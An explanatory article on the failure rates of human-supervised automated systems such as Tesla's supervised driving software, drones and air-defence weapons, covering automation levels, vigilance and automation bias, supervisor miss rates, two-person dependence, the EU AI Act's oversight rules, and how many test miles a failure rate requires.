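# Failure rates of human-supervised automated systems and the limits of human oversight

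## Human-supervised systems and what counts as their failure

A human-supervised system is a machine that carries out a task by itself while a person watches, ready to correct it. Many drones and some air-defence weapons work this way. So does a Tesla running the software sold in the United States as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In July 2026 Tesla posted a video of a 93-year-old woman in San Diego who uses such a car to run errands and visit her family. The car changes lanes and makes turns on its own, but she must still watch the road, as Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*. Tesla added "Supervised" to the name after regulators in California alleged that the company had misled buyers about the software's abilities.

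In the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of the Model S owner's manual, Tesla describes a car that follows bends, negotiates intersections and roundabouts, and enters and leaves highways, but also tells the owner, "You are driving Model S at all times." The car does the moment-to-moment work, and the driver has to notice when it is about to go wrong and brake or steer in time. Tesla warns drivers never to predict where the car will stop or continue, so they have to stay attentive even at easy intersections. A cabin camera checks that they are looking. If they ignore repeated warnings, the software shuts off for the rest of the drive, and five such shut-offs suspend it for a week.

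All of this assumes that the driver is able to supervise the software. Brian White, a trial lawyer who handles car crash cases, told Osmonbekov that some older people are drawn to the software because they have slow reactions or poor eyesight, which also make them a poor backup for it.

### Approving and watching

A person can oversee a machine by approving each action before it happens, or by watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. One setting in older Teslas switches between the two. Tesla's *Navigate on Autosteer* describes a highway feature that, by default, suggests a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm it with the turn signal or the stalk. If the driver does nothing for three seconds, a chime sounds. If the owner turns confirmation off, the car signals, checks for other vehicles and changes lanes without the driver's approval.

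The two jobs differ most when the person's mind is elsewhere. A distracted driver who has to confirm lane changes may miss an exit. With confirmation off, the same driver gets every lane change the software makes, including the bad ones. (Approval is no guarantee either. Someone who pulls the stalk every time without looking has approved nothing in any useful sense.)

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the terms US weapons policy uses for these arrangements. A weapon with a human "in the loop" engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can select and engage targets itself while an operator monitors it and can halt the engagement. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon needs no further intervention once activated. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use a finer scale of five steps, adapted from the roboticist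 Noel Sharkey. The boundary between "in the loop" and "on the loop" falls between the third step, where a program selects targets and a human must approve the attack, and the fourth, where the program attacks unless a human aborts.

People on both sides of the debate over autonomous weapons distrust these labels. Human Rights Watch (2013) argued that supervision can be so limited that a human who is formally on the loop is in effect out of it, and it counted such weapons as fully autonomous. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy magazine, argues that talk of loops implies a continuous human oversight that even existing conventional weapons lack. Both criticisms have merit, since the Pentagon's "in the loop" class includes fire-and-forget missiles, where a person chooses the target but may be unable to correct anything after launch. Whether a supervisor can prevent a failure depends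 on what they can see and how long they have to act, neither of which can be inferred from the label.

### Levels of automation

The usual scale for driving automation in cars comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale has six levels, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, uses the same six.

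| Level | SAE's name | The machine's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Warns, or acts for a moment in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Drives and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and corrects |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives, and asks for help when it cannot go on | Takes over on request |
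| 4 | High driving automation | Drives within set limits | Rides |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives on all roads in all conditions | Rides |

Most of what follows depends on the difference between Level 2 and Level 4 driving automation. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* summarizes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride". A Level 4 car has to reach a safe stop without relying on anyone inside it, while a Level 2 car may continue into danger if the driver does not act. Newly Possible's plain-language guide, *Driving Automation Definitions*, offers a simple test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." By that test nearly everyone is still driving, since NHTSA tells buyers that every vehicle on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention at all times.

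The SAE levels describe which tasks belong to the driver and which to the system, though they are easy to misread as grades of skill. Some owners use Tesla's software for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), but it is still a Level 2 system. The cars that Waymo runs without drivers in mapped areas are Level 4. The assigned roles also don't depend on what people actually do. SAE International states that a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver.

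The level also applies to whichever feature is running, so a single car can change level during a trip. For example, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that Tesla now aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only by adding those cars to its robotaxi fleet, which operates inside fixed zones. The same car could then switch from Level 4 to Level 2 when it leaves a zone.

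SAE wrote its scale for road vehicles, so it applies to drones only by analogy. Suppose an aircraft flies a planned route on autopilot while an operator on the ground follows it on a screen. If the operator has to spot and correct the autopilot's mistakes, the drone is at Level 2, even though it has no pilot on board. If the operator may do other work until the aircraft signals for help, it is closer to Level 3. It reaches Level 4 only if it can finish the flight or land safely without a human response. A drone that a person steers by hand from the ground falls outside the supervised part of the scale. This is teleoperation, which *Robotic Supervised Autonomy* (Li, 2019) distinguishes from supervised autonomy because the human does all the controlling. The matching distinction for road vehicles is between remote driving, where a person steers and brakes from afar, and remote assistance, where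 they only advise.

At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the engineer Mary Cummings warned against taking level numbers literally, because one mission mixes several levels and they vary with the phase of flight. A pilot might land a drone by hand after hours of only watching it cruise, and if the radio link drops, the drone operates without human control whatever its usual level. An armed drone can fly its route under loose supervision and still need a person to select every target, so a human is on the loop for flying and in the loop for firing.

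### Four meanings of failure

People use "failure" for at least four different events, and much of the disagreement about how safe these systems are comes from mixing them up.

A *machine fault* is something the machine does that will cause harm unless the person acts. For example, Tesla warns in its manual that in rare cases the car may not slow down or stop properly for a stop sign or traffic light. Many faults end without a collision, so a count of crashes would leave them out. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) gives a driver's account of one such fault, in which a Tesla failed to stop at an active railroad crossing in August 2026 and nearly drove into a train.

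An *intervention* is any action by which the supervisor overrides or corrects the machine. A driver may intervene because the machine made a mistake or only because they felt uneasy. Tesla tells owners that it expects them to take over at times. A *disengagement*, in the industry's usage, is the point where automated driving ends and a person takes control. The two terms don't quite match. A driver who lightly presses the accelerator to nudge a hesitant car has intervened, but the automation stays on. Unbuckling a seat belt ends the automation, even though the machine may have done nothing wrong.

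A *crash*, or for aircraft a *mishap*, is the physical accident. *Harm to people* is narrower still. Osmonbekov writes that when NHTSA began investigating Tesla's software in 2025, it had identified six reports of crashes in which a car with the software running went through a red light and hit another vehicle, and that four of the six involved injuries. The difference between accidents and harm is greater with drones. The US military's most serious accident category, the Class A mishap, covers deaths and permanent total disability, but also a destroyed aircraft or a loss above a set cost, so a drone that crashes in an empty desert can qualify with nobody hurt. Conversely, a missile that flies perfectly to the wrong building can harm people without a mishap.

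A hypothetical example shows how much the four counts can differ. Suppose a fleet of Level 2 cars drives 10 million miles with the automation on, and the software commits 1,000 faults. Drivers catch 980 of them and miss 20, and each miss ends in a crash. Drivers also intervene 9,020 times when the car would have coped, because they are nervous or want a different lane. Five of these needless interventions cause crashes, for example when a driver brakes hard for a shadow and a van hits the car from behind. The total is 10,000 interventions and 25 crashes, five of which injure someone.

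| Event | Number in 10 million miles | Rate per million miles | Average miles per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Machine fault | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Crash | 25 | 2.5 | 400,000 |
| Crash with injury | 5 | 0.5 | 2,000,000 |

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise one injury crash in 2 million miles, and a critic could truthfully reply that drivers of the same cars on the same roads have to take over, or choose to, every 1,000 miles. The two figures differ by a factor of 2,000.

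None of the four rates shows how good the supervisors are. They missed 20 of 1,000 faults, or 2%, and calculating that requires the number of faults, the number of crashes, and how many of those crashes the drivers caused themselves. The system failure rate is the machine's fault rate times the chance that a supervisor misses a fault, plus the rate of failures that supervisors cause. In real fleets, the number of faults is hard to get because once a driver has braked, nobody can observe what the car would have done. Analysts have to simulate it or make a judgement.

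### Exposure

A count of failures means little without the *exposure*, which is the number of miles, hours or missions over which the failures were counted. The six red-light crashes were reason enough to open an investigation, but one cannot tell whether the failure rate was high or low without knowing how far Teslas drove on the software or, better still, how many red lights they met. Tesla's phrase "in rare cases" also lacks this information.

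Exposure also has to cover the same conditions as the failures. If the crashes happened with the automation on, the miles should be those driven with it on, not the car's total for the year.

Converting a crash rate per mile into a rate per hour requires knowing the average speed. One crash per 400,000 miles is one per 20,000 hours for cars that average 20 miles an hour in a city, and one per roughly 6,700 hours for cars that average 60 on a highway. The highway fleet therefore crashes three times as often per hour, even though both fleets have the same rate per mile. Which unit is fairer depends on where the danger comes from. Distance makes sense for a car, since more miles bring more junctions and more traffic, but time on watch may matter more for the supervisor's attention.

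Failure rates per mission are even harder to convert into rates per hour. Suppose two types of drone each lose one aircraft in 1,000 flights. The first makes half-hour deliveries, so it loses one aircraft per 500 hours. The second patrols a border for 20 hours per flight, so it loses one per 20,000 hours and looks 40 times safer. But if most losses happen at take-off and landing, the second drone is no safer, because its extra hours are spent in the part of the flight where little goes wrong. The difference can be more extreme for weapons. An air-defence battery might stand watch for 2,000 hours, fire four times and hit one friendly aircraft. Its failure rate is then one per 2,000 hours, or one in every four engagements. The rate per engagement is more useful to a pilot who is about to fly past the battery while it is firing.

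### Vigilance decrement, complacency and automation bias

Three terms from the study of human attention and judgement describe how a supervisor comes to miss a fault. They refer to different problems, though writers often confuse them.

The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in a person's detection of rare signals over the course of a watch. For example, an operator scanning a drone's video feed for a particular truck might spot it at once twenty minutes into her shift but miss it in the third hour, although she is still watching and trying to find it. This decline can occur without excessive trust in the machine.

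*Automation complacency* means trusting an automated system enough to check it less than its actual reliability warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recounts how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried out Autopilot, the company's more basic driver-assistance system, in 2016. He was busy with emails and calls, and later wrote in an email, "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits". Someone who seldom checks a system that almost never fails may be dividing their attention sensibly, so one can't call them complacent without knowing the fault rate and how much harm a fault would do.

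*Automation bias* is relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, against other available evidence. Kahn and colleagues divide it into errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alert came. A driver who sees brake lights ahead but waits for the car's warning chime before braking makes an error of omission. Their example of trusting wrong output is the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system showed money missing from local branches, leading to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran those branches. Despite substantial evidence that the system was at fault, those in charge preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

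Complacency and automation bias overlap. Kahn and colleagues use "automation bias" broadly enough to include reduced monitoring, so the term covers both McNeill's missed exits and the Post Office case. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A camera that tracks the eyes may help when a complacent driver has stopped looking at the road. The people who trusted the Post Office's accounts had contrary evidence available, so making them look at the screen for longer would not have helped the postmasters.

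## How a machine fault gets past its supervisor

A machine fault does harm only if the supervisor fails to correct it. As a formula, the system failure rate is

f = a × q + h

where *a* is the machine fault rate, *q* is the miss probability (the chance that the supervisor fails to correct a fault in time) and *h* is the rate of failures that the supervisor causes. For the imaginary fleet in the previous section, that is 100 × 0.02 + 0.5 = 2.5 crashes per million miles.

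*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) uses the same product of *a* and *q* to describe test cars. The product follows from the definitions, but people dispute how *q* behaves. It can vary with the machine even when the supervisor stays the same. A driver will catch a slow drift out of the lane more often than a sudden swerve, and may catch fewer of either after six months without seeing one. If *q* changes whenever the machine changes, nobody can work out the benefit of a better machine from *a* alone.

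### Noticing, understanding, deciding, acting

To correct a fault, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and do it before time runs out. If they fail at any stage, the fault goes uncorrected. Suppose a driver notices 99% of faults, understands 98% of those, makes the right decision for 99% of the faults they understand, and carries out 97% of those decisions in time. They correct 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97, or about 93%, of faults and fail to correct about 7%, though no stage goes wrong more than 3% of the time.

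All four stages must also fit into the same few seconds. Suppose a car starts to drift towards a barrier 2.5 seconds away. A driver who needs a second to notice, half a second to see what is happening, and a second and a half to choose a response and steer is half a second too late. For that fault, *q* is close to 1 for most drivers, however conscientious they are. In the fatal Tempe crash of 2018, the test car first warned its operator 0.2 seconds before impact, according to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025).

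The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why each stage gets harder when a machine does the routine work. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, but most of her points also apply to cars and drones.

Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to faults, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a fault from an operator who is paying attention. If a tank leaks slowly and a controller keeps topping it up, the level looks normal until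 the controller can't keep up with the leak.

Tired supervisors still catch some faults, so Bainbridge's description of this kind of monitoring as "impossible" is too strong if it means that they catch none. According to Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), operators are most likely to spot an abnormal reading when they first check the panels. Detection then falls quickly, because operators tire and expect nothing to be wrong, until it levels off at a low rate. Swain and Guttmann chose an exponential curve for this decline partly for convenience. On this account, *q* becomes high during a long watch but stays below 1, and experiments are needed to measure how high.

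A sudden takeover doesn't give an operator time to understand what the system is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been watching lacks that understanding, and if they have to act at once, they act on very little information. Similarly, a driver who looks up from a phone can see the truck ahead but may not know whether the next lane is free.

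Deciding is also difficult because engineers install the machine to do the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check its work. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can't verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. How much this matters depends on the task. A driver can see that the car is heading for a train without understanding its software, but an officer may have no independent way to check a weapon's classification of a dot on a radar screen.

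Operators become worse at stepping in because their manual skills fade without use. Bainbridge described a formerly experienced operator who takes over after a long spell of monitoring and makes the process swing around its target. The operator then can't tell whether the original fault or their own clumsy corrections are causing the swings. Operators also usually take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. The same concern applies to someone who learns to drive in a car that steers itself.

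She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the most spending on operator training. She also concluded that a failure that unfolds within seconds and without warning requires a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they shouldn't build the process.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and it does not estimate *q*. But she gives reasons to expect *q* to rise as *a* falls: the operator expects fewer faults, gets less practice, and understands less of what is going on. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply her idea to the usual remedies, including training, procedures and more automation, and argue that these can also make the problem worse.

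### When a better machine helps less than it should

Suppose a machine has one fault per 1,000 miles and its supervisor misses 1% of faults. Leaving aside failures the supervisor causes, the pair fails once every 100,000 miles. Engineers then cut the machine's fault rate tenfold, to one per 10,000 miles. If the supervisor still misses 1% of faults, the pair fails once every million miles. But if the supervisor relaxes and misses 5%, the pair fails once every 200,000 miles, which is only a twofold improvement.

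| Miles per machine fault | Miss probability *q* | Miles per failure of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 100,000 |

The pair crashes more often if *q* rises by a larger factor than *a* falls. If the machine becomes ten times better, the crash rate stays the same when *q* rises tenfold, to 10% here. If *q* rises to 20%, the improved machine and its inattentive supervisor crash twice as often as the old pair did.

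The last row of the table shows the limit of this effect. Since *q* can't exceed 1, a machine that commits one fault per 100,000 miles is as safe with a sleeping supervisor as the original machine was with an alert one. Past that point, further improvements to the machine can't make the pair less safe than it was at the start. The danger zone, if there is one, lies where faults are too rare to keep the supervisor busy but still common enough that the machine needs supervision.

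*q* can also rise when the supervisor hasn't changed, because engineers tend to remove common, obvious faults before rare, sudden ones. Suppose that out of every 100 faults, 90 are slow and drivers miss 1% of them, while 10 are sudden and drivers miss 10%. The drivers then miss 1.9 faults in all. If an update removes every slow fault and the drivers stay equally attentive, *a* falls tenfold and the average *q* rises from 1.9% to 10%, but the drivers now miss only 1 fault. A rising *q* therefore doesn't prove that the drivers have become complacent or that the update did harm. Removing faults while attention stays the same can only reduce the number that get through. The pair gets worse only if the supervisor performs worse on the remaining faults or the update adds new ones.

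### Koopman's argument about road testing

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that testing self-driving cars on public roads can become more dangerous as the technology improves. He divides the machine's reliability into five regions and expects the supervisor to behave differently in each.

| How often the machine fails dangerously | What Koopman expects of the supervisor |
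|---|---|
| Every few seconds | Stops the test, since such a car has no business on a public road |
| Fairly often | Stays alert, because another fault may come within minutes, but may tire or respond badly |
| Infrequently | Loses focus, then reacts too late or wrongly |
| Very infrequently, and with a warning for most faults | Pays less attention, but copes well enough with the help of the warnings |
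| Essentially never | Has nothing to do, so it is hard to judge how well they would cope |

Koopman puts the greatest danger in the middle row, which he calls the "valley of degraded supervision". The car still fails often enough to hurt people, but too seldom to keep its supervisor alert. He thinks a company should therefore train and monitor its test drivers more strictly as faults become less frequent, even though a maturing car might seem to need less supervision. The company can relax only when the car by itself is nearly as safe as an ordinary driver.

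The argument makes two claims. The weaker claim is that people supervise less well as faults become rarer, so the pair improves by less than the machine does. Bainbridge's reasons support this claim, which requires only that *q* rise as *a* falls. The stronger claim is that the pair can become more dangerous than it was before, which requires *q* to rise faster than *a* falls. Koopman illustrates this with invented curves. With poor supervisors, the test car's safety dips below that of an ordinary car with a human driver, but better supervisors avoid the dip. The curves show that such a dip is possible, but only measurements of *q* at different fault rates could show whether it occurs in real test programmes.

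A test programme can also harm more people without any valley. In the worked example, the failure rate halved when the machine improved. If this encourages the company to drive three times as many miles, it will have 50% more crashes than before.

Koopman and Osyk want companies that test automated cars to write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the testing is safe enough. It has to show that the supervisor is alert, can respond in time and handles failures adequately, and that the car's faults are of a kind and frequency that people can supervise. The last condition is unusual because it recognizes that successful supervision depends partly on the car. Two cars with the same fault rate can differ greatly in how hard they are to supervise if one drifts and the other lurches.

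Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failure to keep supervisors alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Adding real faults would also raise *a*, so any added faults would have to be harmless imitations.

### Why a second supervisor helps less than multiplication suggests

A company worried about *q* might put a second person in the car. Two people who each miss 1 fault in 100 will both miss only 1 in 10,000, provided the second is as likely to catch a fault the first has missed as any other fault. In practice, both are looking through the same windscreen after the same quiet hour, so whatever hid the fault from one may hide it from the other.

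Nuclear engineers met the same problem when they had to estimate how often one worker would catch another's mistake. Swain and Guttmann's handbook set out a method called the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). In their example, person A does a task and person B checks it. An analyst can square the error probability only if B's errors are independent of A's, a situation they call "most unusual". They therefore defined five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that B fails given that A has failed. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) lists the formulas. The table applies them to two supervisors who would each miss 1% of faults alone, watching a machine that has one fault per 1,000 miles.

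| Dependence | Chance that the second misses what the first missed | With *q* = 0.01 | Chance that both miss | Miles per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | q | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10,000,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19q) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 | 1,680,000 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6q) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 660,000 |
| High | (1 + q) / 2 | 0.51 | 0.005 | 198,000 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |

Adding a second supervisor doubles the wages for supervision and was expected to cut failures a hundredfold. Even low dependence between the two supervisors reduces that to about seventeenfold, and high dependence reduces it to twofold.

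In these formulas, low dependence means a 1 in 20 chance that the second person shares the first one's failure, and otherwise they perform as they would alone. For moderate dependence the chance is 1 in 7, and for high dependence 1 in 2. So even a supervisor who would never miss a fault alone can't reduce failures by more than a factor of 20 under low dependence, or 2 under high dependence. Better training for the second person soon stops helping, and the company would reduce failures more by making the two people less alike.

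According to Swain and Guttmann's guidelines, dependence rises when tasks are close together in time and space, and when the people are similar in status, training and responsibility. Two friends from the same training course are therefore a poor choice to supervise together from the front seats. A second supervisor with a different view of the road and a different job would probably add more protection, although someone watching remotely may have less time to act.

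These numbers deserve little trust. Yang and Park point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for 1 in 20, 1 in 7 or 1 in 2, and recommended revising them when data arrived. Analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park first tried to revise them using student operators who ran a start-up procedure on a simplified nuclear simulator. For eight pairs of actions, their estimates of dependence ranged from 20% to 100%, compared with 5%, 14% and 50% for THERP's three middle levels. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, so the results are weak evidence that THERP is too optimistic. They also concern successive actions by the same person, who may carry a misunderstanding from one step to the next in a way that two people wouldn't.

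An error can also make a later success more likely. Herberger and Boring (2016) discuss this effect, called negative dependence, in *Human Failure Event Dependence*. For example, a supervisor who sees a colleague miss a fault may watch more closely for the rest of the shift. Swain and Guttmann knew of such cases, including rivalry between workers, but thought them rare in nuclear plants and left them out.

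### When the supervisor does harm

A human supervisor is an imperfect safeguard, and can make a sufficiently reliable machine more dangerous. Supervision reduces the failure rate only if the supervisor corrects more faults than the number of failures they cause. This condition is *h* < *a* × (1 − *q*), where *h* is the rate of failures the supervisor causes, *a* is the machine's fault rate, and *q* is the share of faults the supervisor misses. As the machine improves, there are fewer faults to correct, but supervisors may continue to intervene needlessly, as when a driver brakes for a shadow.

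Suppose every uncaught machine fault causes a crash, and the driver's needless interventions cause another 2 crashes per million miles. If the machine commits 1,000 faults per million miles and the driver catches 99% of them, the driver prevents 990 crashes and causes 2. If the machine commits only one fault per million miles and the driver, who has grown inattentive, misses 20% of faults, the pair has 0.2 + 2 = 2.2 crashes per million miles. The machine alone would have one, so stopping the driver from intervening would improve safety.

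A 2014 meta-analysis of experiments by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues found that people and machines together did routine work better as the degree of automation rose. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it tended to cope worse. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer only added to their workload.

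The case for removing the supervisor is strongest where the machine is well understood and its faults are minor. It depends on knowing *a* and *h*, and a company that assumes its fault rate is low can decide too early that the supervisor is unnecessary. *h* may also fall as drivers learn to trust the machine, which would make it worth keeping the drivers for longer. The formula also counts all failures equally. If needless braking dents bumpers but the rare machine fault would drive a bus into a crowd, a supervisor who increases the number of crashes may still save lives.

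### Conditions for effective oversight, and laws that assume them

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) set out conditions for real-time supervision to work, which are close to the four stages above. The supervisor has to understand the system and its outputs, be able to detect failures, and have time to intervene before the harm occurs. Supervision can't prevent harm that arrives faster than a person can understand and react, a problem called a speed mismatch. Engineers set strict limits on a fuel injector in advance, for example, instead of having someone supervise it in real time.

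When no better measure exists, they suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. Say a drone operator is watching during 90% of faults, detects 95% of those, and successfully corrects 90% of the faults detected. The operator corrects 77% of all faults, so *q* is 23%. The calculation is crude, but it accounts for the time spent looking elsewhere, which is commonly left out. If the same operator were tested only while looking at the screen, they would seem to leave about 15% of faults uncorrected.

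Manheim and Homewood also warn that a change of use can undo supervision that once worked. A self-driving car may be designed on the assumption that someone on board can take over in heavy rain. If the owner then sends it to collect the children from school, no one on board can take over, even though the car and its software haven't changed.

Chiodo and colleagues sort the ways that supervision fails into five groups:

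- the machine, for example when it meets an input its designers didn't expect
- the workflow, which may leave the person too little time or authority
- the interface, which may show incomplete or confusing information
- the person, who may be tired, biased or afraid to object
- outside pressure, such as unreasonable laws or demands from an employer

The list comes from consultations with start-ups and from earlier literature, so it doesn't show how common each kind of failure is. Still, only one of the five concerns the supervisor, and the employer or the designer controls much of the rest. When a screening system at a sports stadium let two firearms through, those responsible blamed human error. Chiodo and colleagues think that better integration of people and machine can prevent such failures. They are especially critical of arrangements in which a person can only let the machine continue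 or stop it, and would rather have the machine request the person's input at several points. That could work for a loan application, but there isn't time for it in a car at highway speed.

European law already requires oversight of this kind. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act obliges the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be in a position to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it safely. The Act even tells makers to help them stay aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. "Separately" matters here, because the second check adds little if the second person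 already knows what the first decided. (The Act exempts military systems, and cars and aircraft come mainly under their own safety laws, so Article 14 is a model for rules on them more than a rule they must follow.)

Article 14 describes a supervisor with a low *q* but sets no maximum for *q*. Telling people about automation bias doesn't make them immune to it. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act's underlying belief in effective oversight lacks evidence. Chiodo and colleagues add that supervisors may have to be "superhuman" to meet their legal duties unless designers consider what people can do.

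In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies and argued more broadly that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. He argued that the requirement also does harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame when it goes wrong. A defender of Article 14 could answer that it requires *effective* oversight and makes the maker responsible for designing the system to allow it, so a token supervisor would break the law. That answer depends on enforcement, because a regulator who never measures *q* can't tell a token supervisor from an effective one.

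Green would keep human oversight, but he would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works before the public reviews and approves the plan. For machine supervision, this would mean measuring *q* before deployment, with realistic faults and the people who will do the job, at both the start and end of a shift.

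## How much operation a failure rate needs

When failures are rare, measuring a system's failure rate by running it and counting failures takes a very large amount of operation. In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, or one every 92 million miles. Google's self-driving test cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes, none of them fatal. Human drivers would have averaged 0.014 deaths over that distance. Cars five times as deadly as human drivers would still have had a 93% chance of covering it without a death, so Google's record gave almost no information about the risk of death.

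In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research organisation RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock used these figures to calculate how many miles would be enough.

### Driving without a failure

Suppose a car has the same small chance *F* of a fatal failure in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. It gets through one mile safely with probability 1 − *F*, and through *n* miles with probability (1 − *F*)^*n*, which is very nearly e^(−*Fn*). To rule out a rate of *F* with 95% confidence, the car has to drive so far without a failure that a car with that rate would manage it only 5% of the time:

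e^(−*Fn*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln 20 / *F* ≈ 3 / *F*

For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rule gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. The rule works for any kind of exposure. To show that a weapon hits friendly targets in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements, an army needs about 3,000 engagements without such a hit.

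Even a car that is safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. A car as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, a car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and a car ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If the company decides in advance to allow one death, the distance rises to 4.74 / *F*, or 435 million miles, but the car that is ten times as safe then has a 92% chance of passing. The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* makes a similar point, that the safety of a car ten times better than people could be proven fairly quickly, but adds that the first cars won't be that good.

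### Estimating a rate, and comparing it

A record without failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. Estimating the rate itself requires failures, and their number varies by chance. A count typically varies by about its square root, so a fleet that averages 100 failures will usually have between 80 and 120. Estimating a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence therefore takes (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96, failures. At the death rate for human driving, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. Estimating the rate to within 10% takes four times as many deaths, or 35 billion miles.

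Kalra and Paddock ran the same calculations for injuries and crashes, which are more common.

| What the miles must show with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
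| The rate is lower than this, for a car that is 20% safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distances in the last row give an 80% chance of detecting the safer car's advantage. If the company accepts a 50% chance, 5 billion miles is enough to show a lower death rate. For a car only 5% safer than human drivers, an 80% chance requires 215 billion miles.

Other estimates vary widely. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, lists Volvo's estimate of 5 billion miles to show a 50% improvement and an estimate of 30 billion from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, to show a 99.9% improvement. He objects that these models and RAND's all used a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). His own method gives only millions of miles for California, the United States and China, but 1.9 billion for Sweden, where human drivers have very few fatal crashes. A bell curve fits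 small counts badly, but RAND's 5 billion miles would include about 43 deaths, enough for a bell curve to work tolerably, and the 275-million-mile figure doesn't use one.

The website Driverless Future argues that nobody has to wait for deaths to judge a car's safety, because a car much better than people at avoiding minor crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too. This is a reasonable first check, and a car with a bad crash record after 2 million miles is unlikely to be safe. A good record is weaker evidence, because a car that never scrapes a bumper could still fail to see a lorry across a highway.

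Another option is to test hard situations deliberately. *A Method to Compare the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Gavin of the US Department of Transportation, proposes a mix of physical tests and simulations, 425 in her example, with one failure allowed. If the tests are independent, passing shows a failure rate below about 1.1% per test. Converting that into deaths per mile requires knowing how often each situation occurs on the road and how often a failure in it kills someone.

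### The range around a small count

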